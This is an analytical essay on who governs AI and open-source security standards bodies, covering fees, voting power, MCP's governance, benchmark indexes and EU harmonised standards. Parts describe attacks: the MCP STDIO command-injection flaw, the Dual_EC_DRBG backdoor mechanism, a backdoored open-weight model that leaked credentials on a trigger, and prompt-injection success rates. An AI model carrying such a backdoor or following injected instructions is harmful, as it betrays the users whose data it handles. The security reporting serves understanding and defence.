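Elections by contributors have not made the council independent of the industry. According to OpenSSF's list of council members, five of the six elected members work for IBM, Google, GitHub, Intel and Microsoft, and the sixth works for Kusari, a small software security company. The board's three appointees come from Bloomberg, Ericsson and another small company, DeployHub. The most likely explanation is that companies pay employees to contribute, and those employees make up much of the electorate and most of the candidates.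 The charter limits any group of related companies to two voting seats on the council, a limit that Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have reached.

The council invites anyone to join its discussions and posts recordings of its meetings on YouTube. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) required the council and its projects to hold open meetings except in special circumstances. The 2024 charter has no such clause, so openness now depends more on the council's own policies. Governing board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise.

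CoSAI, the coalition for AI security guidance at OASIS, gives its paying members a more direct say over technical work. Each sponsor has one voting representative on the governing board, as does the technical steering committee. According to CoSAI, the board approves official work products and runs the budget and business strategy, while the committee advises it on technical matters. The committee includes sponsors' representatives and has separate appointed seats for academia, non-profits and governments.

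Individuals can contribute to CoSAI and become maintainers without a sponsor, but they must sign a contributor licence agreement, which covers the rights to what they write. CoSAI's website gives conflicting answers about who appoints maintainers, naming the governing board in one and the technical committee in the other. Whichever body appoints them, volunteers who maintain a guide to securing agents still need the sponsors' approval before CoSAI issues it officially.

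CoSAI is fairly open about this arrangement. Its code page says that technical participation is free because a core group of organisations pays for it. The page lists people from Google and Cisco as chairs of the governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic as chairs of the technical committee. CoSAI's recruitment page offers companies that join "a leadership role". Small companies and universities get guidance they could hardly afford to produce alone, but the sponsors have the final say over its contents.

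### What a vote costs

OpenSSF publishes enough detail to estimate how membership fees relate to voting power. According to its fee table, premier members that already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $250,000 a year, and those new to the foundation pay $270,000. General members pay between $5,000 and $50,000, depending on how many people they employ. Associate members, which are universities, non-profits and government bodies, pay nothing. All members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges companies a separate fee.

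Each premier member appoints one person to the governing board. General members elect one representative for every ten of them, up to three. Contributors to the technical projects elect one representative. Associate members can nominate candidates for one seat, but the board chooses who fills it. The chair of the technical council also sits on the board.

The OpenSSF board page lists 19 people, 13 of whom appear to represent premier members, since they carry none of the other titles. Probably only 18 of the 19 can vote, because the charter removes the technical chair's vote if it would give a group of related companies three votes. The current chair works for GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and both companies already have a representative. The table below uses 60 general members as an illustrative figure and assumes that all 267 active contributors OpenSSF counted in 2025 could vote.

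| Group | Votes on the board | Share of all votes | Share for each member or voter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 premier members | 13 | 72.2% | 5.6% |
| 60 general members | 3 | 16.7% | 0.28% |
| Associate members | 1 | 5.6% | None directly, because the board chooses |
| 267 active contributors | 1 | 5.6% | 0.02% |

On these assumptions, a premier member has 20 times the voting power of a general member. The ratio depends only on the number of general members. If *N* general members share three seats, each has 3/*N* of a seat, so a premier member, with a whole seat, has *N*/3 times the voting power. OpenSSF had 117 members of all kinds in 2025, about 15 of them with premier seats. That left at most about 102 general members, so the ratio was at most about 34 to 1.

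An OpenSSF general member with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 for an average of one-twentieth of a seat, or $100,000 per seat, which is less than half the premier price. A firm with 5,000 employees pays $50,000 for the same share, or $1 million per seat, so a large company that wants influence has a good reason to become a premier member. These averages slightly overstate general members' influence. In a past election, each general member had one vote, and those who backed a losing candidate were represented by someone they hadn't chosen, whereas a premier member appoints its own representative.

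Someone who only uses the software has no vote and cannot buy one, unless they persuade their employer to join. A contributor without an employer that pays for membership has very little voting power. Contributors have more influence over the technical council, because they elect two-thirds of it, and the council probably matters more than the board for most of what happens inside a project.

Among the companies, OpenSSF spreads power fairly well. No group of related companies can cast more than two votes, so Microsoft and GitHub together have 11.1 per cent, as do IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. But premier members as a class have far more than the simple majority needed to pass a budget, and could even amend the charter if the Linux Foundation agreed. The board needs only half its 18 members present to vote, so five could carry an ordinary decision at a meeting of nine. Premier members compete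 with one another and won't agree on everything, but the rules contain little to stop them from getting their way on questions where large technology companies share an interest, such as how much security work customers can demand from them.

### What a board can make maintainers do

The OpenSSF governing board can't order the maintainers of Security Insights to accept the new field. OpenSSF's charter gives the board no vote on individual code changes, and each technical project makes those decisions under its own rules. The board also can't easily replace the maintainers, because existing maintainers vote on new ones.

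The board can influence the project indirectly. It approves the budget, so it can decline to pay for work it considers unimportant. It can also create a conformance programme, which checks whether products follow a project's specification. Under the charter, the board asks the project's technical leaders for input on such a programme but establishes it itself. If customers came to expect the resulting label, companies would follow whatever the programme tested for, and the work of maintainers who ignored it might become less useful.

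OpenSSF's technical council can archive a project, as it has done with a working group on securing critical projects. The project loses its place in OpenSSF, but its maintainers can keep working on the code elsewhere because it normally carries a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. They would lose OpenSSF's support and possibly the right to use the project's name.

The companies that employ maintainers may have more power over them than the board does. A company can assign a maintainer to other work without consulting the project. Under the Security Insights rules, a maintainer who has been inactive for six months may move to emeritus status, and needs the active maintainers' agreement to return. The company cannot dictate its employee's vote under the project's rules, but it doesn't need to if it can end her involvement. Rules that spread votes among several organisations help,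 because one company's decision then removes only some of the maintainers.

Boards elsewhere have more formal power. At CoSAI, the sponsors' board can refuse to approve a finished document. OWASP's board can make the final decision on any dispute that reaches it and change the rules for handling later ones. Contributors to either project can still reuse much of the material under its licence, but they can't issue it as official guidance, and much of a security guide's value comes from being official. For example, a bank's auditor is likely to ask whether the bank follows OWASP's list rather than a contributor's improved copy.

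### The alliance without a visible charter

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with a list of partners and a set of aims, but no published charter explaining who would make decisions. The alliance passed 120 members within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). These members had endorsed a shared position without any public account of how the alliance would settle disagreements.

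The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wrote that an industry consortium was a good idea but that having one company largely direct it was "a little troubling". He thought companies would now find it easier to contribute code and research without seeming to join an NVIDIA programme, and wondered why NVIDIA hadn't started there. His editor-in-chief, Alan Shimel, had called for a single neutral home when the alliance was new.

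Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation joined the alliance as a partner at its launch, before taking it over, and even then described its role as providing a neutral place for competitors to work together. The foundation formally announced the move on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026).

The transfer changed who runs the alliance, but how its members share power is less clear. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites companies, researchers and governments to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. They apply through the Linux Foundation's enrolment system. The page doesn't set out board seats, fees or voting rules, so a university deciding whether to apply can't learn from it whether members will vote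 on that guidance or whether larger companies will have more votes.

The foundation's other projects suggest how the alliance might be governed. The *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* of the Confidential Computing Consortium, which develops ways to protect data while a computer is processing it, follows the same general form as OpenSSF's. Members join a fund that raises and spends money for technical projects, and a governing board can amend the fund's charter. If the alliance adopts this form, the members that pay the most will probably appoint most of its board, while its technical work stays open to anyone. That arrangement would be reasonable for building scanners and sandboxes but poor for writing advice to regulators, because the companies with the most votes would often be the ones the regulations cover.

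The alliance's main proposal so far, a draft for the AI incident-report exchange SAFE, would set a stricter standard. According to the Linux Foundation, the draft recommends that no single vendor or industry segment control SAFE's findings, and that its governance be independent and include representatives from across the AI ecosystem. OpenSSF's current charter could not meet that standard, because it limits each corporate group but lets large companies together hold most of the votes. SAFE would need more seats for people outside the industry, such as customers whose data an agent had exposed. Companies that might have to report their own failures wrote the first version of the draft, and inviting feedback on it doesn't settle who will decide which comments to adopt.

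New members also have to pass vetting. Mark Weatherford of NVIDIA told Tech.eu in Prague that there were some applicants "you may not want to be part of this". A group that plans to exchange confidential incident reports shouldn't admit everyone who applies. But the alliance's supporters argue for open models partly because closed developers decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and the Linux Foundation is doing something similar if it vets applicants without publishing its criteria. The consequences are smaller, since rejected applicants can still download the alliance's open-source tools, but they may lose any say in the rules and access to confidential findings.

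OpenSSF's charter is a possible model for the criteria. Its board may exclude applicants only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to all members, and not because they compete with existing members. The rule has allowed politically awkward members such as Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, which had a representative on the board listed in OpenSSF's 2025 report. Huawei is no longer on the board, and neither is JPMorgan Chase. The alliance could adopt the same rule without sharing sensitive reports with every member, because it could set separate conditions for access to them.

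### Can a foundation be neutral when its members pay?

The Linux Foundation's case for hosting the alliance depends heavily on its neutrality. The Stack's *Nvidia Moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation* quotes its promise that the community can move faster under the foundation's "neutral governance". In November, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* called OpenSSF a "trusted, neutral hub" for AI security. Critics object that a foundation is unlikely to work against the interests of the companies that fund it.

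OpenSSF's figures support part of the objection. Its thirteen premier members pay $250,000 each, or $3.25 million a year in total. Sixty general members would add between $300,000 and $3 million, depending on their size. The premier members would then supply between 52 and 92 per cent of the dues, and they hold about 72 per cent of the votes. The Linux Foundation keeps 9 per cent of the first $1 million OpenSSF receives each year and 6 per cent of the rest. That comes to $225,000 from the premier fees alone, so the foundation also has some reason to keep large members happy.

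Grants add to this dependence. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a related project that funds security work, manage the money. Five of the seven donors belong to corporate groups that already have people on OpenSSF's board. The grants pay for work that volunteers could not easily fund, and they don't prove that any donor has influenced a technical decision. But they make it harder for OpenSSF to take a position that all its big donors dislike, such as supporting strict liability for insecure software.

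A foundation can be neutral between some groups but not others. Between competing companies, the claim of neutrality is mostly justified. OpenSSF limits the votes of each corporate group, the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, and a company can't keep another out just for being a rival. Moving the alliance out of NVIDIA's control was an improvement, even if some of its rules remain unclear, because NVIDIA can no longer decide on its own to drop a project, rename the alliance or turn away a competitor.

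The claim is weaker in the dispute over open weights. On the day of the launch, the Linux Foundation published an argument that open models and weights are essential to secure AI. It may well be right. It also works with Anthropic on Project Glasswing, so it isn't hostile to developers of closed models. But it has taken a side on a question that governments are still considering, and it now runs an organisation that plans to advise them on it. Officials who receive that advice should read it as the position of an industry group. The same caution applies to some of the foundation's critics. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, publishes its own AI security frameworks, which compete for attention with the work of the Linux Foundation's projects.

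OpenSSF is only weakly neutral between industry and the public. Governments, universities and non-profits share one of about 18 board votes, and the rest of the board chooses who casts it. Their present representative, Rebecca Rumbul, runs the Rust Foundation, which supports a programming language. She may represent them well, but they can't replace her if they think she doesn't. OpenSSF could let them elect their own representative and give contributors a second or third seat. Associate members pay no fees, so the foundation would lose no income from them by letting them vote. The premier members would have to agree to these changes, and they would still have a majority on the present board afterwards.

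## How shared code and drafts become standards

An open-source project's decisions can bind people who never joined it. Other developers may copy a design until avoiding it becomes impractical, or a formal standards body may adopt it. Organizations that score or certify products may test them against the design, and a law or government purchasing rule may refer to it.

| Route | Who has the last word | Whether an outsider can appeal |
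|---|---|---|
| Market adoption | The original project's maintainers | Only to the same maintainers, though anyone can fork or leave |
| Formal standards body | The body's voting members or its leadership | Anyone can at the IETF, but only national members can at ISO |
| Scoring or certification | The company that publishes the score or issues the certificate | Rarely for scores, while certifiers normally hear appeals from their own clients |
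| Law or procurement | A government or regulator | Through a court, or by persuading a government to object |

### How MCP spread

MCP, the protocol for connecting tools to agents, became a standard through market adoption in about a year, largely because it saves work. If ten agents each need a custom connection to 100 tools, developers have to write 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool only has to implement the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. Each agent that supports MCP gives toolmakers another reason to support it, and each new tool that supports it gives agent makers another reason to do so.

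Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and released it as open source in November 2024. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and VS Code had adopted it, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. By then, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, was calling it "the industry standard", although no standards body had voted on it.

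The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project set out a formal decision-making process in July 2025. Anyone may submit an "enhancement proposal", which the maintainers then review for sponsorship (Model Context Protocol, 2025). That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The foundation's other two initial projects were goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

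The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, member recruitment and new projects. The projects themselves keep "full autonomy over their technical direction", according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2025) at the time of the move. Eight Platinum member companies have seats on the board (The Stack). The board also appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each of the eight, to set requirements for new projects and review applications. After the foundation grew to 146 members (Techzine, *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*), a committee built this way left 138 without their own representative. At OpenSSF, by contrast, contributors elect most of the technical council.

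Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, a group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. Neither the board nor the committee approves changes to the protocol. Two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Neither role has a term limit. Soria Parra helped create MCP at Anthropic.

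Changing the rules is harder still for an outsider. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it. Eight people are listed as Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers, so an amendment needs six votes and any three members could block it. But the Lead Maintainers could in principle replace those three. The main outside check is that LF Projects, a company in the Linux Foundation, must also agree to amendments.

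Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, in order to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to a copy of the original Model Context Protocol governance proposal. The rule stops a company from claiming a seat or refilling it when an employee leaves, but a company can still employ several maintainers. The project's list of maintainers doesn't include their employers. The project has brought in people from outside Anthropic, such as Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, whom its blog announced as a Core Maintainer in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

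The donation therefore made MCP only partly neutral. Anthropic gave up ownership and can no longer close MCP or change its licence on its own. But Anthropic said that the governance model would stay the same, and the same maintainers kept making the technical decisions. Under the rules, a developer who dislikes one of those decisions cannot appeal to anyone above the Lead Maintainers.

*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of MCP, which strengthened the way MCP checks who is connecting and added a deprecation policy, a set of rules for retiring old features. The policy doesn't give anyone a vote, but people without one now have time to adapt before a feature they use disappears.

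### A dispute over a default

An MCP server, the program that offers a tool to an agent, can run on the user's own machine. In that case, the agent's software starts the server by running a command and exchanges text with it through the operating system's standard input and output channels. This method is called STDIO in MCP.

In 2026 OX Security reported that text from users could reach that command unchecked. Tom's Hardware explained that the behaviour came from MCP's reference software kits, so developers who built on them inherited it. For example, if a website let customers assemble their own agents and add MCP servers through a form, a stranger could enter a command that copies the site's passwords, and the site's software would run it.

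OX's research led to more than ten published flaws rated high or critical, in products including LiteLLM, LangFlow, Flowise and Windsurf, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic also considered STDIO a secure default and held developers responsible for checking their inputs, but VentureBeat cautions that "expected" was the only word Anthropic put on the record.

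Other companies took a similar position, according to replies collected in *Ox Security Report*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. The makers of Cursor said the behaviour was by design, because a user must approve any change to the settings file. Google's team for Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, said it was a known issue that they did not plan to fix soon. The blogger found this agreement alarming, and noted that Anthropic had quietly changed its security documentation to advise caution with STDIO.

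Anthropic's position has a sound technical basis. Software that starts other programs must run commands, and a check strict enough to block every dangerous command would probably block many useful ones too. The mistake in the website example is letting strangers write the command. But OX has the better argument about who should be responsible for preventing that mistake. If each developer has to add the check, some will forget. A single safer default in the reference kits, such as a list of permitted programs that a developer must deliberately extend, would protect thousands of developers who have never thought about the problem.

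Nobody outside the project could settle the argument. OX could publish its findings, LangFlow's makers could fix LangFlow, and any developer could fork the kits and add a check while staying compatible with other MCP tools. But to change what others received by default, they had to persuade the maintainers. Press reports after the donation still presented Anthropic's answer as decisive.

### Adoption by a formal body

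A formal standards body can give outsiders more rights, depending on its rules. At the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the working group's chairs, then to the area's director and the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. ISO gives the right of appeal to its national members, so a British programmer who objects to an ISO text must first persuade the British Standards Institution to take up the case.

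An open-source project can seek international approval for a specification it has already finished. The Joint Development Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation, can submit the specification to ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, for a vote by national members. SPDX, an open-source format for listing a program's components, became an international standard this way in 2021. The procedure is quick, and working software already shows that the specification can be used. But the national members vote only after the project's contributors have made most of the choices.

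A public process can also approve a standard whose weakness only one participant knows how to exploit. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that came mainly from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and that NIST published in a 2006 standard. Encryption uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the traffic.

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. It is easy to add a point *P* to itself *s* times, which gives the point *sP*, but practically impossible to work backwards from *sP* to *s*. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s* and works as follows:

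1. It computes *sP* and takes the point's first coordinate as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It computes *tQ*, takes the first coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and outputs the rest.
3. It repeats the process with *t* in place of *s*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. After seeing one output, that person can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point *tQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, and the first coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and the person can then predict every later number. The attack is infeasible for anyone who doesn't know *d*.

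In 2006 outside cryptographers showed that the output was slightly biased, which is a defect in itself. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, described the possible back door in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone, because they could not tell whether anybody knew *d*. That November, Bruce Schneier wrote that nobody should use the generator. People closer to the process had known of the risk for longer. Two cryptographers at Certicom had described it in a 2005 patent application, and emails that NIST later released show that one of its staff asked in 2004 where *Q* came from.

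The standard nevertheless stayed in force for years. The public text contained no proof that the NSA had kept *d*. Dual_EC was one of four generators in the standard and much slower than the others, so many experts assumed that hardly anyone would choose it. An appendix let users generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but only products that used the standard's points could get the certificate that US government buyers require. The security company RSA had also made Dual_EC the default in a widely used toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly putting a back door in its products.

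In September 2013, newspaper reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly suggested that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual_EC within days and removed it in a revised standard finalised in 2015. Another party may also have gained the secret advantage. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a *Q* different from the standard's. Researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point in 2012. Whoever replaced it could probably decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers, using a design that Juniper had left in place.

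In 2014, outside experts reviewing NIST's procedures advised it to hire more cryptographers and to feel free to reject the NSA's advice. NIST's 2016 rules for developing cryptographic standards commit it to openness, balance and technical merit, and to acknowledging the NSA's contributions. US law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. The reforms make it harder for an unexplained constant to get into a standard, but they depend on NIST's staff asking where it came from and refusing to continue without an answer.

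### When suppliers help to write the test

Few buyers can test dozens of AI models themselves, so many consult rankings. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index to help them choose. The index came with a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release models, helped write.

This list is the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, which NVIDIA and Microsoft described in October in guidance for companies that run open-weight models. It has five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types of risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). NVIDIA has built the taxonomy into Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it launched on the same day as the index. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the tools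 combine the risk definitions with tests and "targeted post-training", further training meant to correct weaknesses. Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance contributed.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains how the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless requests on similar subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses, which gets more weight, with the share of harmless ones it answers, since a model that refused everything would be useless.

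The weight given to refusals can change how models rank. Suppose the score is a weighted average, *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*, where *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests, *C* is the rate of answering harmless ones and *w* is the weight on refusals. Model A refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 60 per cent of harmless ones. Model B refuses 80 per cent and answers 95 per cent. If *w* is two-thirds, B wins 85.0 to 83.3. If *w* is 0.8, A wins 88 to 83. Both weights favour refusals, and neither is obviously wrong. A supplier that knew how its models behaved would have a reason to argue for the weight that improved their ranking.

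The choice of risks has a larger effect. Industry partners identified the harms that most concerned them, and the index starts with those on which nearly everyone agrees. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, which are matters of judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to cover more risks later. The caution is reasonable, since a score for ideological preference would partly measure the scorer's own politics. But the index also postpones malicious tool calls, in which a model uses a tool to do damage, and these matter a great deal to anyone choosing a model for an agent.

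The Safety Index measures whether a model refuses harmful requests from its user, so a weakness against hidden instructions in a web page would not directly lower the model's score. The security start-up Gray Swan, which launched its own tracker in the same week, tested models against prompt injection, which includes such hidden instructions. Attackers succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They succeeded against the best closed model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3 per cent of the time.

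None of this shows that NVIDIA shaped the index in its own favour, and some evidence suggests it did not. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker would do the same. That makes NVIDIA's open models look less safe than they might be if a careful company deployed them. NVIDIA also worked with Gray Swan on 12 new safety benchmarks, even though NVIDIA's models rank badly on the tracker. Gray Swan, one of the partners in Artificial Analysis' taxonomy, says it pays for its public tests independently and controls the findings.

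A supplier that knows the definitions early and well can gain an advantage even if they are unbiased. NVIDIA helps to define the risks, supplies tests for them and offers training methods to reduce them. If it trains its own models on examples much like the test questions, their scores will rise faster than their safety. Outsiders won't be able to detect this by reading the taxonomy on GitHub, just as they couldn't find *d* by reading the Dual_EC standard. Artificial Analysis could limit the problem by keeping some questions secret from every supplier and replacing them regularly.

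Suppliers know a lot about how models fail, and excluding them would lose some of that knowledge. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes another index with a similar name, for which seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The experts based their opinions on public documents and the companies' survey answers, then averaged them. This method gives a supplier less influence over the grade, but it reveals less about how a model behaves under attack. The better arrangement would let suppliers propose risks and tests while people with no model to sell choose among them.

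Help Net Security notes that anyone can currently propose a revision to the taxonomy on GitHub, but Artificial Analysis decides what its index measures. It uses a similar model for its Cyber Index, which scores how well agents find and fix flaws. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched that index with NVIDIA, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI, and some of its three benchmarks come from partners. A developer who thinks the scoring is unfair can complain in public or ask buyers to use a different ranking.

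### Certificates and the evidence behind them

Certification goes further than a score, because a certifier states that a product or organisation meets the requirements in a particular document. But many AI standards are too general to test. For example, two auditors may disagree about whether a company has met a requirement to "manage security risks".

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June under the Joint Development Foundation, is trying to fill this gap. It writes two layers of specifications. The Requirements and Guidance layer restates international standards and legal frameworks as requirements for a particular kind of component, such as a model or an application. The Assessment Enablement layer gives criteria and instructions for testing whether a component meets those requirements. For example, a general duty to control access might become a requirement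 that an agent use only the tools on an approved list. An assessor would then try to make the agent use an unlisted tool.

Appia's other main idea is that evidence should pass down the supply chain. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that sorts patients' messages by urgency, which a software company built on another developer's model. The developer has already shown that the model meets the modules for models, so the software company reuses that evidence and adds evidence only for what it has built, such as the assistant's access to patient records. The hospital then needs to check how it has installed the assistant. Neither the software company nor the hospital has to retest the model, which should help small companies most, since they can least afford to repeat the work.

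The evidence applies only if the hospital uses the same model that the developer tested. In their October guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that further training, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its ordinary performance. They recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a user confirm that a downloaded file matches the original. A model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether it has been altered, as researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery showed. They used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a back door in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside Codex and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials.

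But a signature on a file doesn't show what is running a month later. TRACE, a proposed standard for AI agents, is meant to provide that evidence. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII developed it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August, according to *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026). In attestation generally, a chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The hospital could compare this fingerprint with that of the version an assessor approved. It would have to trust the chip's maker, which could be AMD or Intel, two of the companies that developed the standard. Attestation also doesn't show that the software is safe, so it can complement Appia's tests but can't replace them.

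Appia's first members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products assessors might test against its criteria. Other first members include Nemko, which sells testing and certification; Naaia, which sells compliance software; and Armilla AI, which works on insuring AI. Armilla's chief executive said that shared criteria would let insurers price AI risk. If insurers use the criteria this way, a company that has never heard of Appia might have to follow its specifications to get affordable cover. The launch list includes no consumer group, hospital or patients' organisation, though Appia's director, Craig Shank, justified the work by citing the interests of people whose loans, schools and jobs depend on AI decisions.

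The firm that issues a certificate normally decides whether the client has met the written requirements. International rules require certifiers to have a process for handling appeals from clients and complaints from others. A patient could therefore complain that a certified assistant had exposed her records, but she could not use that process to argue that Appia's criteria were too weak. Certificates can also cover less than buyers assume. IBM obtained certification for the management system behind its Granite models under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This kind of audit examines how a company organises its AI work, and a well-run company can still produce a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

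### Standards with legal force

The EU's AI Act gives certain standards legal effect but leaves them formally voluntary. The Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Developers must take measures against attackers who poison the training data or craft inputs to make the model fail. The Act leaves the details of these measures to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

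Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A recruitment software company may use other methods, but it has to prove that they meet those requirements. Following the standard will be cheaper and safer for most companies, so the people who write it will in practice decide much of what the law requires.

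JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, drafts European standards for AI. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, while 9 per cent represented civil society. The companies included Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The group argued that the EU had handed decisions about fundamental rights to a private process in which large companies could outnumber everyone else.

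The voting rules partly limit companies' influence. Experts draft the text, but national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on it, so four Microsoft employees can't outvote a country. Companies also know what is technically possible, and without them a security standard might include requirements that nobody can meet. But drafting usually matters more than voting, because national bodies receive a long technical text and mostly accept or reject it. Their delegations also depend on experts who can spend years on unpaid committee work, which favours large employers. The EU pays for organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part, but they have no vote. The figures show unequal access to drafting, but they aren't enough to establish that companies have weakened any particular requirement.

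Delays have further limited outside influence on the standards. In October 2025, with the AI standards well behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC allowed them to be published after one successful vote instead of the usual two. They also assigned small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Companies needed the standards, and the Commission was about to propose postponing the law's high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. But dropping the second vote gives outsiders one less chance to persuade a national body to object.

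The Commission makes the final decision on whether a standard gets its legal effect. It can refuse to publish the reference, and it can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, but an ordinary citizen cannot. The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless strengthened the public's position. It ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four of them free of charge. The second ruling makes it harder for the standards bodies to charge people to read rules they may have to follow.

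Volunteers also contribute to this process through the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project that collects advice on AI security. The project has an official liaison with the standards bodies and, by its own account, has contributed about 70 pages to the security standard for the AI Act. Its contributors didn't need to belong to a national delegation or work for a large employer to do this, but JTC 21 and the national bodies decide how much of their material is kept. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also relies on harmonised standards.

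### Many bodies, loosely coordinated

A company that wants to secure an AI agent can now consult NIST, OWASP, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and several Linux Foundation projects, and may get different advice from each. OWASP alone has two AI security projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) promotes its own model scorecards at RiskRubric.ai, which compete with the Safety Index.

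Individual companies also write drafts. IBM has turned its internal practices for the Granite models into an "AI Baseline", a set of minimum requirements for open-source AI projects. Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, present it as an extension of OpenSSF's existing baseline for all open-source software, and write that IBM may offer it to a body such as OpenSSF if enough people are interested. This is a normal and often useful way for a standard to begin, since IBM has already tried the practices on real models, but it also means that IBM's own models meet the draft before anyone else has read it.

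In April 2026 eight initiatives agreed to coordinate as MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). According to MOSAIC, the founders were NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the two OWASP projects, the SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security and BIML, a research institute for machine-learning security. They met for an afternoon in Washington, at a forum the AI Exchange organised with SANS. They decided to communicate through GitHub, to avoid creating more committees and to remain fully independent.

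MOSAIC could fix part of the problem with little effort. If two groups use different names for the same attack, they can agree on one, and if both plan a guide to securing agents, one of them can stop. It can't make them agree when their interests differ, because every participant keeps the right to publish what it likes. The founding list also omits the bodies with the most direct influence over products: CEN, CENELEC, OpenSSF and the Agentic AI Foundation.

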